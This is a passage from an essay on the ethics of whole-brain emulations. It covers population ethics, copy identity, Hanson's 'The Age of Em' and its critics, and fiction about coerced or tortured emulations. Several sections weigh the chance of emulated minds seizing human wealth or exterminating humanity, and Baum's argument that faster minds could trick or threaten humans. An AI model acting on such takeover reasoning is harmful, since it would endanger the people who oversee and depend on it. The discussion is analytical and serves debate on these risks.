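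The researchers could also ask the selected ems to decide, hour by hour, whether to live through their work or skip ahead and find it done. Skipping wouldn't threaten an em's survival, so her fear of dying would not affect her answer. Employers would also have less reason to select for either answer, provided the work got done. If an em loved life but skipped fifteen hours out of sixteen, the researchers would learn how she valued her working hours, which a survey of her attitude to death could not show.

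### Adding a trillion lives

Even if we knew exactly how each em felt, we would still have to decide how to add the lives up. In a simple example, a world has 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, on a scale where zero is a life no better or worse for the person living it than no life at all. A trillion ems then join them, with lives that are either just worth living, at +1, or just worse than nothing, at −1. For now, the example assumes that the humans are unaffected.

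| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total above a critical level of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 500 billion | 50 | 480 billion |
| Humans and ems at +1 | 1,500 billion | about 1.5 | −520 billion |
| Humans and ems at −1 | −500 billion | about −0.5 | −2,520 billion |

On the total view, ems at +1 triple the value of the world, and ems at −1 make its total value negative. The two ems might be hard to tell apart, since the only difference could be whether she enjoys slightly more or slightly less of her day than she endures. With a trillion copies, a small mistake about a single life could therefore mean being wrong about whether ems make the world much better or much worse.

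This makes Hanson's case fragile, as the earlier probabilities show. If the ems have a 70 per cent chance of being at +1 and a 30 per cent chance of being at −1, their expected contribution is 400 billion. If the chance of +1 is 51 per cent, the contribution falls to about 20 billion, and below 50 per cent it is negative.

On the average view, a population is better the higher its welfare per person. Both em worlds are then changes for the worse, because adding people below the existing average lowers it. This fits the common feeling that we should not replace a rich, happy world with a crowded, poor one. But the view also has the strange implication that if everyone lived in torment at −10, adding people at −9 would be an improvement.

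A critical-level view subtracts a threshold, set at 2 in the table, from the value of each life and adds up the results. An em at +1 therefore makes the world worse by existing, even though it is glad to exist. Defenders can say that creating a person is justified only if the life will be clearly good. However, the view can also rank adding miserable people above adding contented ones. A trillion ems at +1 lower the total by 1,000 billion, but 100 billion ems at −5 lower it by only 700 billion, so the second group ranks higher. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion.

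The total view has its own notorious result, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons*. On this view, however good the lives of 10 billion people are, some much larger population would be better, even if everyone in it had a life barely worth living. In the example, 501 billion ems with a welfare of +1 each would be better than 10 billion humans at 50.

Hanson's scenario sounds more attractive than that because nobody in it has to give anything up. But Parfit showed that the attractive version can lead to the repugnant one:

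1. Begin with 10 billion humans at 50. Add a trillion ems at +1, without harming anyone. The ems are glad to exist, so it is hard to say that the world has become worse.
2. Now share things out, so that every human and every em lives at 2. The total rises from 1,500 billion to 2,020 billion, the average rises from about 1.5 to 2, and nobody is worse off than anyone else. This seems to be an improvement.
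3. The result is about a trillion people at 2. If neither step made things worse and the second made them better, this world is better than the original one.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Armstrong would presumably reject the first, since he wanted better lives rather than more of them. An egalitarian may also be uneasy about that step, because it creates a world in which a few people live fifty times as well as the rest. Others accept the conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory that leads to it may still be good, since every known alternative also has results that are hard to accept.

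Hanson, however, said the ems would have a quality of life similar to ours, which in this example would put them at 50 as well. The total would then rise to 50,500 billion, the average would stay the same, and the outcome would be no worse by any of the three ways of adding up. He needs the total view only if he is wrong about this and the ems' lives are much worse than ours but still worth having.

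He does seem to hold something like it. When a member of the reading group proposed abundance for everybody, Hanson replied that this requires strict limits on population growth, and so means abundance for people who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". The phrase is odd because poverty leaves someone worse off than she could be, and a person who never exists has no welfare to compare.

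In comments on Econlib (2016), Hanson objected to a critic who called him indifferent to an event that Hanson had rated as lowering the total value of the future from 5.0 to 4.9. He replied that a loss of that size would be huge if the future was worth a great deal. He is right on the total view, but the critic's discomfort is understandable, because the total would be the same whether everyone was slightly inconvenienced or a few people lost everything.

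He was less fair to another commenter, whose horror at the em future he attributed to a belief that only creatures made of particular atoms can be conscious or matter morally. Some people may believe that, but under Tononi's theory, ems on ordinary computers would have no experience because of how the hardware is wired, whatever atoms it is made of. If the theory is right, the trillion ems add nothing to any column of the table.

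People may also want descendants for reasons other than increasing total welfare. In the Minds Almost Meeting episode *Future Generations*, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss the idea that our lives get part of their meaning from the people who come after us. Callard finds this disturbing because it makes humanity resemble a pyramid scheme. She argues that there will be a last generation, whose lives would have no meaning, and that this would undermine the generation before it, and so on back to ours. If her objection fails, the idea gives people a reason to want successors, but no reason to prefer a trillion of them to a few billion.

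### Whether ending a copy is death

It will often be unclear where one em's life stops and another begins, though the table counts lives as if this were obvious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected employers to find it convenient to start a copy for a job and switch it off afterwards, which in a sense kills a person.

One participant in the online discussions planned to split into a thousand copies, let them all work for an hour, and then delete every copy except one chosen at random. He thought this would be more like losing some memories, most of which he would have forgotten anyway, than like 999 deaths. He expected that after a few rounds he would feel sure of surviving, because the remaining copy would always remember having survived.

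He took his view of identity from Parfit, who discusses a similar case involving sleeping pills. Some pills cause amnesia, so a person who takes one may stay awake for an hour and, the next morning, remember nothing of the last half-hour. Nobody thinks that somebody died during the night. An hour-old copy is in much the same position as a person still awake after taking the pill, since someone will wake tomorrow with all her memories except the most recent. Parfit argued that this kind of psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whether or not the person who wakes is strictly the same person.

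The comparison to forgetting works less well the longer a copy runs. A copy switched off after an hour may lose only a conversation and a half-finished contract. After ten years, she could have a marriage and a trade that no other copy shares, and switching her off would destroy them. On Parfit's view, ending a copy becomes gradually worse as she diverges from the saved file, with no particular day on which it changes from forgetting to death.

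A critic can say that this measures the wrong thing. Death is usually bad because of the future it takes away, and an hour-old copy has as much future to lose as a ten-year-old one. The person who took the pill will be alive the next day, whereas the copy will be gone and only somebody very like her will remain. Whether that should console her depends on whether she cares about surviving herself or only about someone with her memories and plans surviving. People who have thought about this for years still disagree, so an em in her position could reasonably be unsure.

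Theories of well-being also disagree about how to compare one em who runs for twenty-four hours with a series of twenty-four copies who each start from the same file and run for an hour. If every hour is equally pleasant, a hedonist who accepts the total view would consider the two equally good. The copies might even do better, since each would start fresh. But none of them could finish a book or make up after a quarrel in its single hour, so the series would be worse on a theory that values achievement or friendship.

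A person's consent before being copied doesn't fully settle how her copy may be treated. A member of the reading group thought it would be easy to find people who don't identify with their copies and would agree to almost anything being done to them. A guarantee that the copy won't be left in abject pain might be enough. But the person who signs may never face the consequences. The copy remembers signing but can change her mind, and by then her consent is what matters. Some participants hoped to avoid the problem by merging a copy's memories into another copy before deletion. Very little would be lost if that were possible, but nobody knows whether it is.

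### Whether identical copies count twice

A harder puzzle arises if two copies never diverge. A hospital might run its em surgeon on two computers in step, so that one can take over if the other fails. Both computers receive the same inputs and go through the same states. If the surgeon enjoys her morning, has the world gained one pleasant morning or two?

Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two identical runs of a mind produce two experiences rather than one. If the second run added nothing, torturing someone would add no suffering as long as an identical torture was happening elsewhere. In a large enough universe, every possible experience probably does happen elsewhere, so no one could change the total amount of suffering. Bostrom found this hard to accept, since it would mean that the pain itself gave people no reason to prevent it.

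Many people, however, feel that a second identical life adds less than the first, just as a library gains little from a second copy of a book. The comparison is a poor guide to welfare, because an em's life is valuable to the em herself, whereas a book is valuable to its readers. It is more persuasive for someone who thinks that variety in lives and achievements makes the world better. That person could agree that two identical surgeons enjoy twice as much pleasure as one, and still prefer two different surgeons.

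If duplicates counted only once, both the hopes and the fears for em society would shrink. A trillion ems descended from a thousand people might then add far less than a trillion to the total if each life were worth +1, and subtract far less if each were worth −1. But this would apply only to exact duplicates. Two copies with different clients would diverge within the first sentence of their first meetings and have separate experiences from then on.

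## 2016: "The Age of Em" and its critics

For years, people arguing about whether ems would be glad to exist had only rough sketches of their lives to go on. Hanson (2016) described those lives in far more detail in *The Age of Em*. He assumes that people can make ems cheaply but can't usefully redesign them beyond small "tweaks", and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then works through topics from cooling pipes to swearing, applying what economists, physicists and psychologists mostly agree on.

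### Speed, growth and clans

The typical em in Hanson's scenario thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so she experiences a full day in 86 seconds of clock time. If her job is physical, she needs a body only a millimetre or two tall so that it can keep up with her thoughts. She can chat comfortably with anyone within about 15 kilometres, because a signal travels that far and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to her like a tenth of a second. Conversations lag over longer distances, which is one reason ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space.

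Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. He bases this partly on history, since growth became much faster when people took up farming and again when they took up industry. He also notes, in a passage Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that today's factories can make their own mass in similar machines in one to three months. For a human investor, monthly doubling would multiply the economy about 4,000 times in a year. An em running at the typical speed would experience each doubling as taking 83 years, which is growth of less than 1 per cent a year, so to most workers the economy would seem to grow more slowly than it does today.

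In an interview for Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, Hanson said the whole era would last roughly a year or two of clock time, which a typical em would experience as a millennium or two. He says little about what would come next.

Hanson argues, as he did in 1994, that copying would keep wages low. He now estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, and that the thousand most productive clans would earn most of them. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he told Fitch that a few hundred human types might supply most of the world's labour. If a thousand clans made up a population of a trillion, the average clan would have a billion members, all with the same name.

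Biological humans would live on their investments, as in Hanson's earlier work. They would live away from the em cities, which he had described as probably toxic to them in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014). Their total wealth would grow, but their share of the world's wealth would shrink. Hanson expects ems to feel grateful to humans but not to respect them. Humans would find the ems hard to follow, since a typical em would live through almost three years in one human day. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) quotes the book's warning that humans who own no part of the em economy are "likely to starve".

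### A plumber's day

In the interview, Fitch brings up one of Hanson's examples, a plumber who makes a hundred spurs to get through the day's jobs. Suppose her name is Ruth and she looks after a city's cooling pipes.

Like most working ems, Ruth is near the most productive age for her job, which Hanson puts at fifty or more. She is probably married, religious and an early riser, because he thinks such people get more done. She wakes in a beautiful virtual bedroom. Her clan provides a voice in her ear that gives advice based on what has worked for other Ruths. She can also look at older copies in the same job to see how her life is likely to go.

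After breakfast, a hundred Ruths set off for a hundred different jobs, and each works for about twelve hours. Hanson cites research on fatigue suggesting that workers lose about 0.1 per cent of their performance with each minute of work and regain 1 per cent with each minute of rest. After an hour, a Ruth is 6 per cent below her best and needs six minutes to recover. Hanson therefore expects many tasks to last about an hour, and a spur made for a single task would finish before she needed a break. The Ruths swear at stuck valves and tease their teammates. If one of them finds a customer's strongroom unlocked, she leaves it alone because such an unusual temptation looks like a test. Ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality.

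In the evening, the Ruth who had the most productive day carries on, and the other ninety-nine end or retire. She spends her free time with her husband in a virtual world, then splits again in the morning. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes the book's description of this virtual world, where ems never "see, hear, feel or taste grime or anything ugly or disgusting".

Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a job by a factor of two or three. An em who works twelve hours a day needs hardware for all twenty-four, whereas a spur needs it only while she works, which by itself would halve the cost. But the clan gives up whatever the spur could have learned from the job, so Hanson expects ems to use spurs for tasks that aren't worth remembering, which he thinks make up most em work.

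If he is right, leisure would be a tiny part of em experience, however splendid it was. The hundred Ruths work 1,200 hours between them, and only one of them gets an evening, of perhaps four hours, so leisure makes up about one waking hour in 300. Ruth can't tell this from her own memory. At breakfast, every Ruth remembers decades of pleasant evenings, because only a Ruth who had an evening is there the next morning to split. If asked then, she would say that a quarter of her waking hours were her own. Yet each Ruth who goes out to work has only a one in a hundred chance of an evening that day.

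Alexander describes a more extreme version. An employer gives one em a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of her each morning, makes the copies work for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday and starts work in a good mood. At any moment, 99.9 per cent of the employer's ems are working.

### Slow retirement

The ninety-nine Ruths who don't carry on could retire to a slower speed instead of ending. Hanson told Fitch that this option often satisfies people who object to erasing spurs. He thinks it reassures them too much, since ems would resent slowing down and see it as failure. He compares retirees to ghosts, who would be everywhere, preoccupied with the past, unable to influence much, and dull to talk to. Ems who had never been spurs would eventually join them, because after a few subjective centuries a mind becomes too set in its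 ways to compete with younger ones.

Slow retirement is cheap because the cost of running an em falls roughly in line with its speed, and Hanson thinks this probably holds down to at least a millionth of human speed. But a slower em experiences less before the era ends.

| Ruth's speed | Running cost compared with a typical working em | Time she experiences before the era ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed | the same | 1,000 years |
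| Human speed | one thousandth | 1 year |
| A thousandth of human speed | one millionth | about 9 hours |
| A millionth of human speed | one billionth | about 30 seconds |

If Ruth's clan retired ninety-nine spurs to human speed every day, the retirees would together cost as much as one working em after ten days and as much as about 360 after ten years. A clan that earns little more than its running costs couldn't afford that for long. It could slow the spurs much further, but then retirement would hardly differ from storing them as files. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says ems could count on "a comfortable indefinite retirement". He accepts that unrest or collapse in em civilisation would limit how long retirees could expect to last, and this limit is severe in an era of only a year or two.

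### Work, skill, clan and team

Hanson thinks the em world does well by utilitarian standards, because so many ems would find their lives worth living and productive people tend to be happier. He also thinks most people judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are. He expects ems to do well by that standard too, because they would be agreeable and conscientious, and would lie and steal less than people do now.

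Productivity and happiness may be linked partly because people work better when their marriages and evenings go well. A spur would still have the good mood from those evenings, but she wouldn't have another evening like them.

Hanson expects ems to value industriousness, work more than we do and be extremely good at their jobs. He estimates they would be about as elite, compared with people today, as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Some would have long projects as well as short tasks. A very fast programmer, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime building one large piece of software.

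Hanson predicts that clans will be another source of pride, because they will pay for young ems to do impressive things that many copies can boast about later in life. If Ruth designs a famous aqueduct at twenty-five and her clan then copies her a million times, all million Ruths remember designing it. On an objective list theory that counts achievement as a good, it isn't obvious whether each Ruth has a great achievement or they all share one.

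With a billion other Ruths, though, being Ruth wouldn't make anyone feel special. So Hanson thinks ems would take their clan for granted and identify more with their job and team. Employers in the larger labour markets would copy whole teams together. The members would almost never separate, would spend most of their free time with one another, and would end or retire together. A spur on such a team would at least finish the day among friends. But Fitch points out that if employers wanted more copies of a wife than of her husband, some of the wives would wake up without him.

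Susan Wolf thinks meaning requires loving something worthwhile and engaging with it. Ruth's day could be quite meaningful by that standard, because the pipes stop thousands of minds from overheating, even though ninety-nine of the Ruths who fixed them won't remember doing so. Work that served no worthwhile purpose would not be meaningful by Wolf's standard, however proud the team was of it. So even if Hanson is right that ems will find their work meaningful, they could be mistaken.

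Hanson knows that the em era will repel many readers. He asks them to see it as its residents do before disowning these descendants, and to listen to the ems' criticisms of our own era. He doesn't insist that this will change anyone's mind, and allows that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their own values.

In his interview with Fitch, Hanson compared humans facing the em era to farmers before the industrial revolution. A farmer who thought of his children as farmers by nature would have expected them to lose out, but one who sent them to the city could hope they would do well there. The comparison helps counter simple prejudice, but farmers' children could move to the city in large numbers, whereas Hanson expects almost all successful ems to be copies of a few hundred or a thousand people. That would leave out nearly everyone else.

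### How sure Hanson is

Hanson presents all this as a baseline, with details that others can change. In a sentence quoted by Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to usefully inform "at least 30%" of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. If his analysis is useless when they don't hold, those figures suggest he gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance. Fitch reports that Hanson put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

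Most of Hanson's detailed predictions don't depend on one another. He told Fitch that he almost never combines several guesses to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject what he says about swearing and still accept what he says about wages. Much more of the book depends on a few assumptions, especially that ems stay humanlike and that markets are free, and his critics mostly challenged those.

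### Would the economy double every month?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague and close friend, wrote on Econlib that the book's "single craziest claim" is that the economy would double every month. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws and scarce materials, and would be amazed if ems doubled even the present growth rate. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), he called one-in-a-million odds of such monthly doubling generous, even if ems arrive.

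Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He added in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the growth rate has twice risen more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had been taking to double. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome obstacles at an accelerating pace. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, but they make odds of one in a million look overconfident.

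This dispute about the forecast matters much more to humans than to Ruth. Humans live on investments, so slower growth would leave many of them short of money. Once copying had pushed wages down, Ruth's working day would be much the same whether the economy doubled in a month or a decade. Slower growth might even help her if it made the era last long enough for her to have a real retirement.

### Would employers copy the most docile people?

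Caplan's main objection concerns whom employers would copy. Hanson often argues that ems will behave in a certain way because humans do and ems are copies of humans. But he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. In that case, he wrote in another post on Econlib (2016), at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

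Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan checked pages from three of the book's six sections and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong to 80 per cent. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan commented on 23 quotations. Hanson set aside four as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan said he couldn't judge. Of the remaining 19, Caplan accepted 7 and rejected 12, which made Hanson 63 per cent wrong. Six of the rejections rested on Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like, and without those Hanson would be wrong on just under a third. The sample is small, and the two men scored it themselves. Still, the results suggest that Caplan's premise affects a large share of the book's account of social life and much less of its economics.

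Caplan's comments describe an extreme case: robot-like ems that have no personality in the human sense, never disagree with one another, and get upset only when they disappoint their masters. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like this, and asked Caplan to name a worker who was. He also pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 (about twelve hours a day, six days a week), and that we still recognise them as human.

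Hanson agrees with part of the objection. He told Fitch that humans had domesticated themselves during the farming era, becoming more docile, and that modern schools and firms reward people for doing what they are told. He expects this trend to continue among ems, who would probably also be less creative. So he and Caplan disagree about how far this trend would go.

Whether employers would choose extremely docile emulations depends on how much talent they would have to give up to get obedience. Suppose that one person in a million has the ability to found a successful clan, that one in a thousand is as docile as Caplan imagines, and that the two traits are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, 8,000 would have the ability, but only 8 of them would also be that docile. The best of the 8,000 would probably be better at the job than the best of the 8, so an employer would choose from the smaller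 group only if extreme docility were worth more than the difference. That might be true for checking pipes, but it seems less likely for persuading customers or inventing things.

Caplan also doubts that ems would be comfortable. Hanson says that they needn't suffer hunger, pain or sudden death, and Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten them with all three. Hanson answers that pain seems to motivate people only in the most routine, physical work, and that nobody gets the best out of today's top performers by torturing them. Caplan replies on Econlib that this evidence comes from workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they produced a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He adds that past slave owners often had to guess how hard someone could work, so high quotas led to a lot of wasteful punishment, but an owner with thousands of near-identical copies would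 know almost exactly what each could do.

Caplan is right that we can learn little about captive workers from research on free ones, though a single weapons programme isn't enough to show that terror generally improves skilled work. His two objections are also in tension. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he says that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources torturing and scaring them. If so, the more successfully employers select for docility, the less reason they have to cause pain. A population of perfectly willing servants might be quite happy, which would satisfy a hedonist but appal someone who thinks a good life requires friends and projects of one's own.

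### Would ems stay human for long?

Alexander likes the book and accepts most of its reasoning, but thinks Hanson doesn't follow it far enough. Hanson suggests that many productive ems might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant can already do this, and expects ems to adopt the tweak within about ten minutes of the start of the em era.

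He then considers stimulants. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An em has no biological body to harm, and its owner can reload it from a backup if its mind deteriorates. Researchers could try each adjustment on thousands of copies. If employers also controlled the part of an em's mind that produces pleasure, they could make workers who never wanted to think about anything except their task. Alexander doubts that such workers would fall in love. He sees almost no interesting difference between their world and the "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms trade only with one another and no humans are left.

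In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help with that. Evolution kept these traits because they worked, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them instead of removing them. He limited this prediction to the early em era and offered no long-term assurances.

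Hanson's examples work well for managers and inventors but less well for spurs, who do most of the work in his scenario. A spur who exists for one hour doesn't need a break, has little use for office politics, and can leave hidden opportunities to somebody else. Hanson also expects about a thousand useful tweaks to be available by the time wages fall, so employers would have plenty to experiment with even if nobody could redesign a whole mind. Alexander's forecast therefore looks plausible for the most numerous ems but much less so for their managers.

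Hanson also accused Alexander of seeing value only in leisure. He found this ironic, because Alexander wrote long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, and was the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy. But Alexander chose to write those essays. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply asked why ems would have any time for work they chose themselves, whether or not anyone would buy it. Employers might make many copies of Alexander to work as psychiatrists and never give any of them free time to write.

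Even if Hanson is right about how ems would behave, Alexander doesn't accept that judging their world from the inside would settle whether it is good. He concedes that a utilitarian would struggle to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day because they were selected for it. But *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and people read it as a warning. He distrusts those who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, because they usually imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own. Hanson at least presents values that would upset such people. Alexander knows that his own values are provincial and says he would defend them anyway.

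### Are ems people?

Hanson says he leaves aside whether ems are conscious and asks only how they would live. Caplan doesn't believe him, and argues on Econlib that if Hanson were neutral, about half the book would be about biological humans, whereas the true figure is nearer 2 per cent. Hanson replies that very little happens to humans during the em era, and that it would be awkward to keep replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans. Caplan finds the first answer bizarre, since humans in this scenario become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wants to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religions.

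Any judgment of Hanson's scenario depends completely on whether ems are conscious, but his forecast of what they would do doesn't, because an em behaves like the person it copies either way. Caplan thinks ems would feel nothing, so he calls the scenario "very bright", with immense prosperity for humans. If ems are conscious, he thinks their lives would be "hard, if not hellish".

People's beliefs about consciousness could still change the forecast. Caplan expects most humans to treat ems about as well as they treat video game characters, and to write laws accordingly. Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either regard their ems as human and expect them to be treated decently, or have to be killed against their will. The first volunteers would therefore have reason to demand good terms, but that doesn't show that anyone would honour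 those terms after the scan.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about the risk to humans. Hanson hopes ems would protect human property, for reasons he gave in earlier work. Caplan objects that many generations of ems would pass in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing what humans own, he says, the chance over the year would be around 40 per cent. That figure requires about a hundred generations. At the typical em speed, only forty generations of twenty-five years each would fit in a human year, and the risk would be about 18 per cent.

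After a public debate in 2016, Hanson commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30 per cent. The exact figure makes little difference to his disagreement with Caplan. In an earlier Econlib exchange, Caplan had asked him to rate possible futures, which Hanson did from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop any AI and die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the em stage, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing. He lowered the 5 to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year into the em era, and went on to defend that drop as a huge loss. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that an infinite number of ems wouldn't make up for it.

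Caplan doesn't expect it to happen, because he thinks docile ems would be no threat to anyone. If he is right, selecting for docility would narrow ems' lives but also make humans safer.

### Should anyone build this world?

Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, thinks Hanson skipped the question of whether to create ems at all. Baum is also more worried about humans than Hanson is. If ems are so much smarter than humans and want profit, he argues, they could surely trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth, and humans would die out or scrape by. Hanson proposes subsidies to speed the arrival of the em era and smooth the transition, a position Baum calls "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

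Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that some people have always been much smarter than others, and the less smart have usually kept their property. Wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated even now. He thought humans should worry more that the em era would last only a year or two and that nobody knows what comes next. The history he cites is relevant, but it concerns differences between humans who think at about the same speed, whereas ems could do a year's planning overnight.

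Hanson said that he had tried not to take much of a position on whether the em world would be good, and that a section near the end of the book neutrally reviews many ways of judging it. Caplan had already complained that Hanson keeps presenting the em era favourably and, when someone disputes the picture, says that he is only describing what will happen.

One of Hanson's policy proposals does fit with neutrality. He wants faster progress on models of how brain cells work. He argues that ems would arrive suddenly and without warning if those models were the last missing piece, but more gradually and predictably if computing power were. Someone who expected ems anyway and disliked the idea could support that research to avoid a shock. But a subsidy meant to bring the em era sooner makes sense only if sooner is better, and Baum is right that this needs an argument.

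In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Baum argues for caution. He thinks the biggest risk is that ems wouldn't be conscious, so replacing humans with them would end everything that makes life worth living. Even the possibility of this counts against uploading, but how much depends on what happens to humans. If humans would stay rich and in charge, as Caplan believes, unconscious ems would be useful machines and nobody would lose anything. But nobody would be left to benefit from them if Baum is right that humans would die out.

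Baum also asks whether ems would manage the planet better than humans do. Fast minds might solve problems such as climate change before these became unmanageable. But if ems all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them. Baum doesn't claim to know which consideration matters more.

He considers holding back the research that uploading would need, mainly in neuroscience and imaging. The same research improves medicine and helps people find landmines, and he thinks these benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term. He thinks some research may eventually need to be restricted, and that people should decide which research before the technology exists.

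## 2010 to 2021: Emulations that belong to someone else

Low wages and selection could make an em's life bad, but she could also be miserable in a rich society with generous labour laws if somebody else had her file. That person could choose her surroundings, speed and work, and restart her from an earlier save whenever she objected.

Hanson saw this danger in 1994 and compared it to software piracy. He warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. Torture would leave no physical evidence. Someone with the file could also keep restarting her from the same point and trying different methods until one changed her values as he wanted. Hanson did not advocate such experiments, but he thought that if they worked, someone would run them.

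Thieves would gain most where free ems are well paid. In the earlier lawyer example, hardware costs 4,000 a year per em. If lawyers earn 5,000, a thief who keeps a stolen copy's wages makes 1,000 a year after paying for hardware. If a minimum wage keeps pay at 50,000, the thief makes 46,000. So a law that protects free ems from poverty also raises the reward for stealing them. The thief also doesn't have to pay for the stolen em's training.

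He thought uploads might become somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies, with skulls that would self-destruct on command or if anyone broke in, and they might refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography. But a self-destructing skull protects only the copy inside it, and each backup an em keeps is another file to steal. If thieves have a one in a thousand chance of getting any given file in a year, an em with ten files has about a one in a hundred chance of having at least one stolen that year.

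### Suffering as the purpose

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some societies record the minds of their dead and send some of them to virtual hells, where the aim is suffering itself rather than the labour that Hanson's thief wants. Two academics, Prin and Chay, secretly enter their own species' hell to bring back evidence against it, and only Prin gets out. The system revives anyone who dies there so that they can suffer more. Chay eventually stops believing that any other world exists. Since she suffers less without hope, her captors give her a whole life in a quiet religious refuge, wait until she has something to lose, and bring her back.

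A biological prisoner may go numb, lose her mind or die, any of which limits what a torturer can do to her. Chay's captors can reverse all three because they control her memory and surroundings as well as her body.

The hells' supporters in the novel believe that fear of hell keeps the living in order. A government that wants suffering for that reason can pay for a hell out of taxes, as it pays for prisons, even though torture is unprofitable. The supporters' argument is flawed, because the deterrent is people's belief in the hell, and a convincing fake might deter them just as well. But that would not help Chay if her government wanted revenge or feared that someone would expose the fake.

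### Six months in a few seconds

In "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* written by Charlie Brooker, the motive is more ordinary: a woman called Greta pays a company to copy her mind into a small egg-shaped device so that the copy can run her household. The copy thinks of herself as Greta and refuses to spend her life making toast. Matt, the company's technician, leaves her alone in an empty white space and speeds her up, so that three weeks pass for her in a few seconds of his time. When she still refuses, he puts her through another six months, after which she begs for something to do.

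Greta's consent doesn't settle how anyone may treat her copy, and researchers could face the same problem with a volunteer. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an emulation would be bound by a contract it "had no part in signing", and whether researchers could ethically end it if it stopped working.

Matt's method would probably be cheap. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, six months of experience costs the same whether it takes six months or six seconds to run. At 4,000 a year, breaking Greta's copy would cost about 2,000. A firm that wanted a thousand identical workers could break one, save her in that state and copy the file, which would bring the cost of breaking to about 2 per worker.

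At the end of the episode, the police have obtained a confession from a copy of a murder suspect, and an officer leaves the copy running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute. The copy would live through 1.44 million years on Christmas Day alone, which would cost 5.76 billion at the same price. A household appliance firm could afford what Matt did to Greta's copy, but nobody would casually do what the officer did unless computing were almost free.

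A law against inflicting bodily pain would not stop Matt, because he doesn't inflict any. A Gizmodo report on a talk by Anders Sandberg raises the possibility of giving ems a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in the society outside. An owner could still isolate an em, but six months of isolation for the em would also take six months outside, and somebody might notice during that time.

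### A worker who always starts fresh

The pseudonymous author qntm wrote the short story "Lena" (2021) as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable image of a human brain. The title refers to a model's photograph, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. In the story, researchers scan Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, in 2031. American courts later rule that he has no right to control how others use the file, and laboratories and firms copy it freely. Together, the copies live for more than 152 billion subjective years, about as much experience as the 8 billion people alive today would have in nineteen years.

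Firms prefer Acevedo's image because it cooperates. Most other images wake up in terror, and operators have to force them through a procedure before they will work. Acevedo was calm and interested in the research when he was scanned, so his copies wake up ready to help, especially if the operator tells them the year is 2033. A copy works well for 200 to 300 hours of its own time, working for about a third of that time. The quality of its work then falls, and after roughly another hundred hours it revolts.

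An operator who restarts the file every 300 hours never faces the revolt. Over a year of running time, he goes through 29 copies, each of which believes it has just left the scanner. None does more than about a hundred hours of work, and none can remember being lied to. The operator hardly needs to cause pain, because he can end each copy before it becomes angry.

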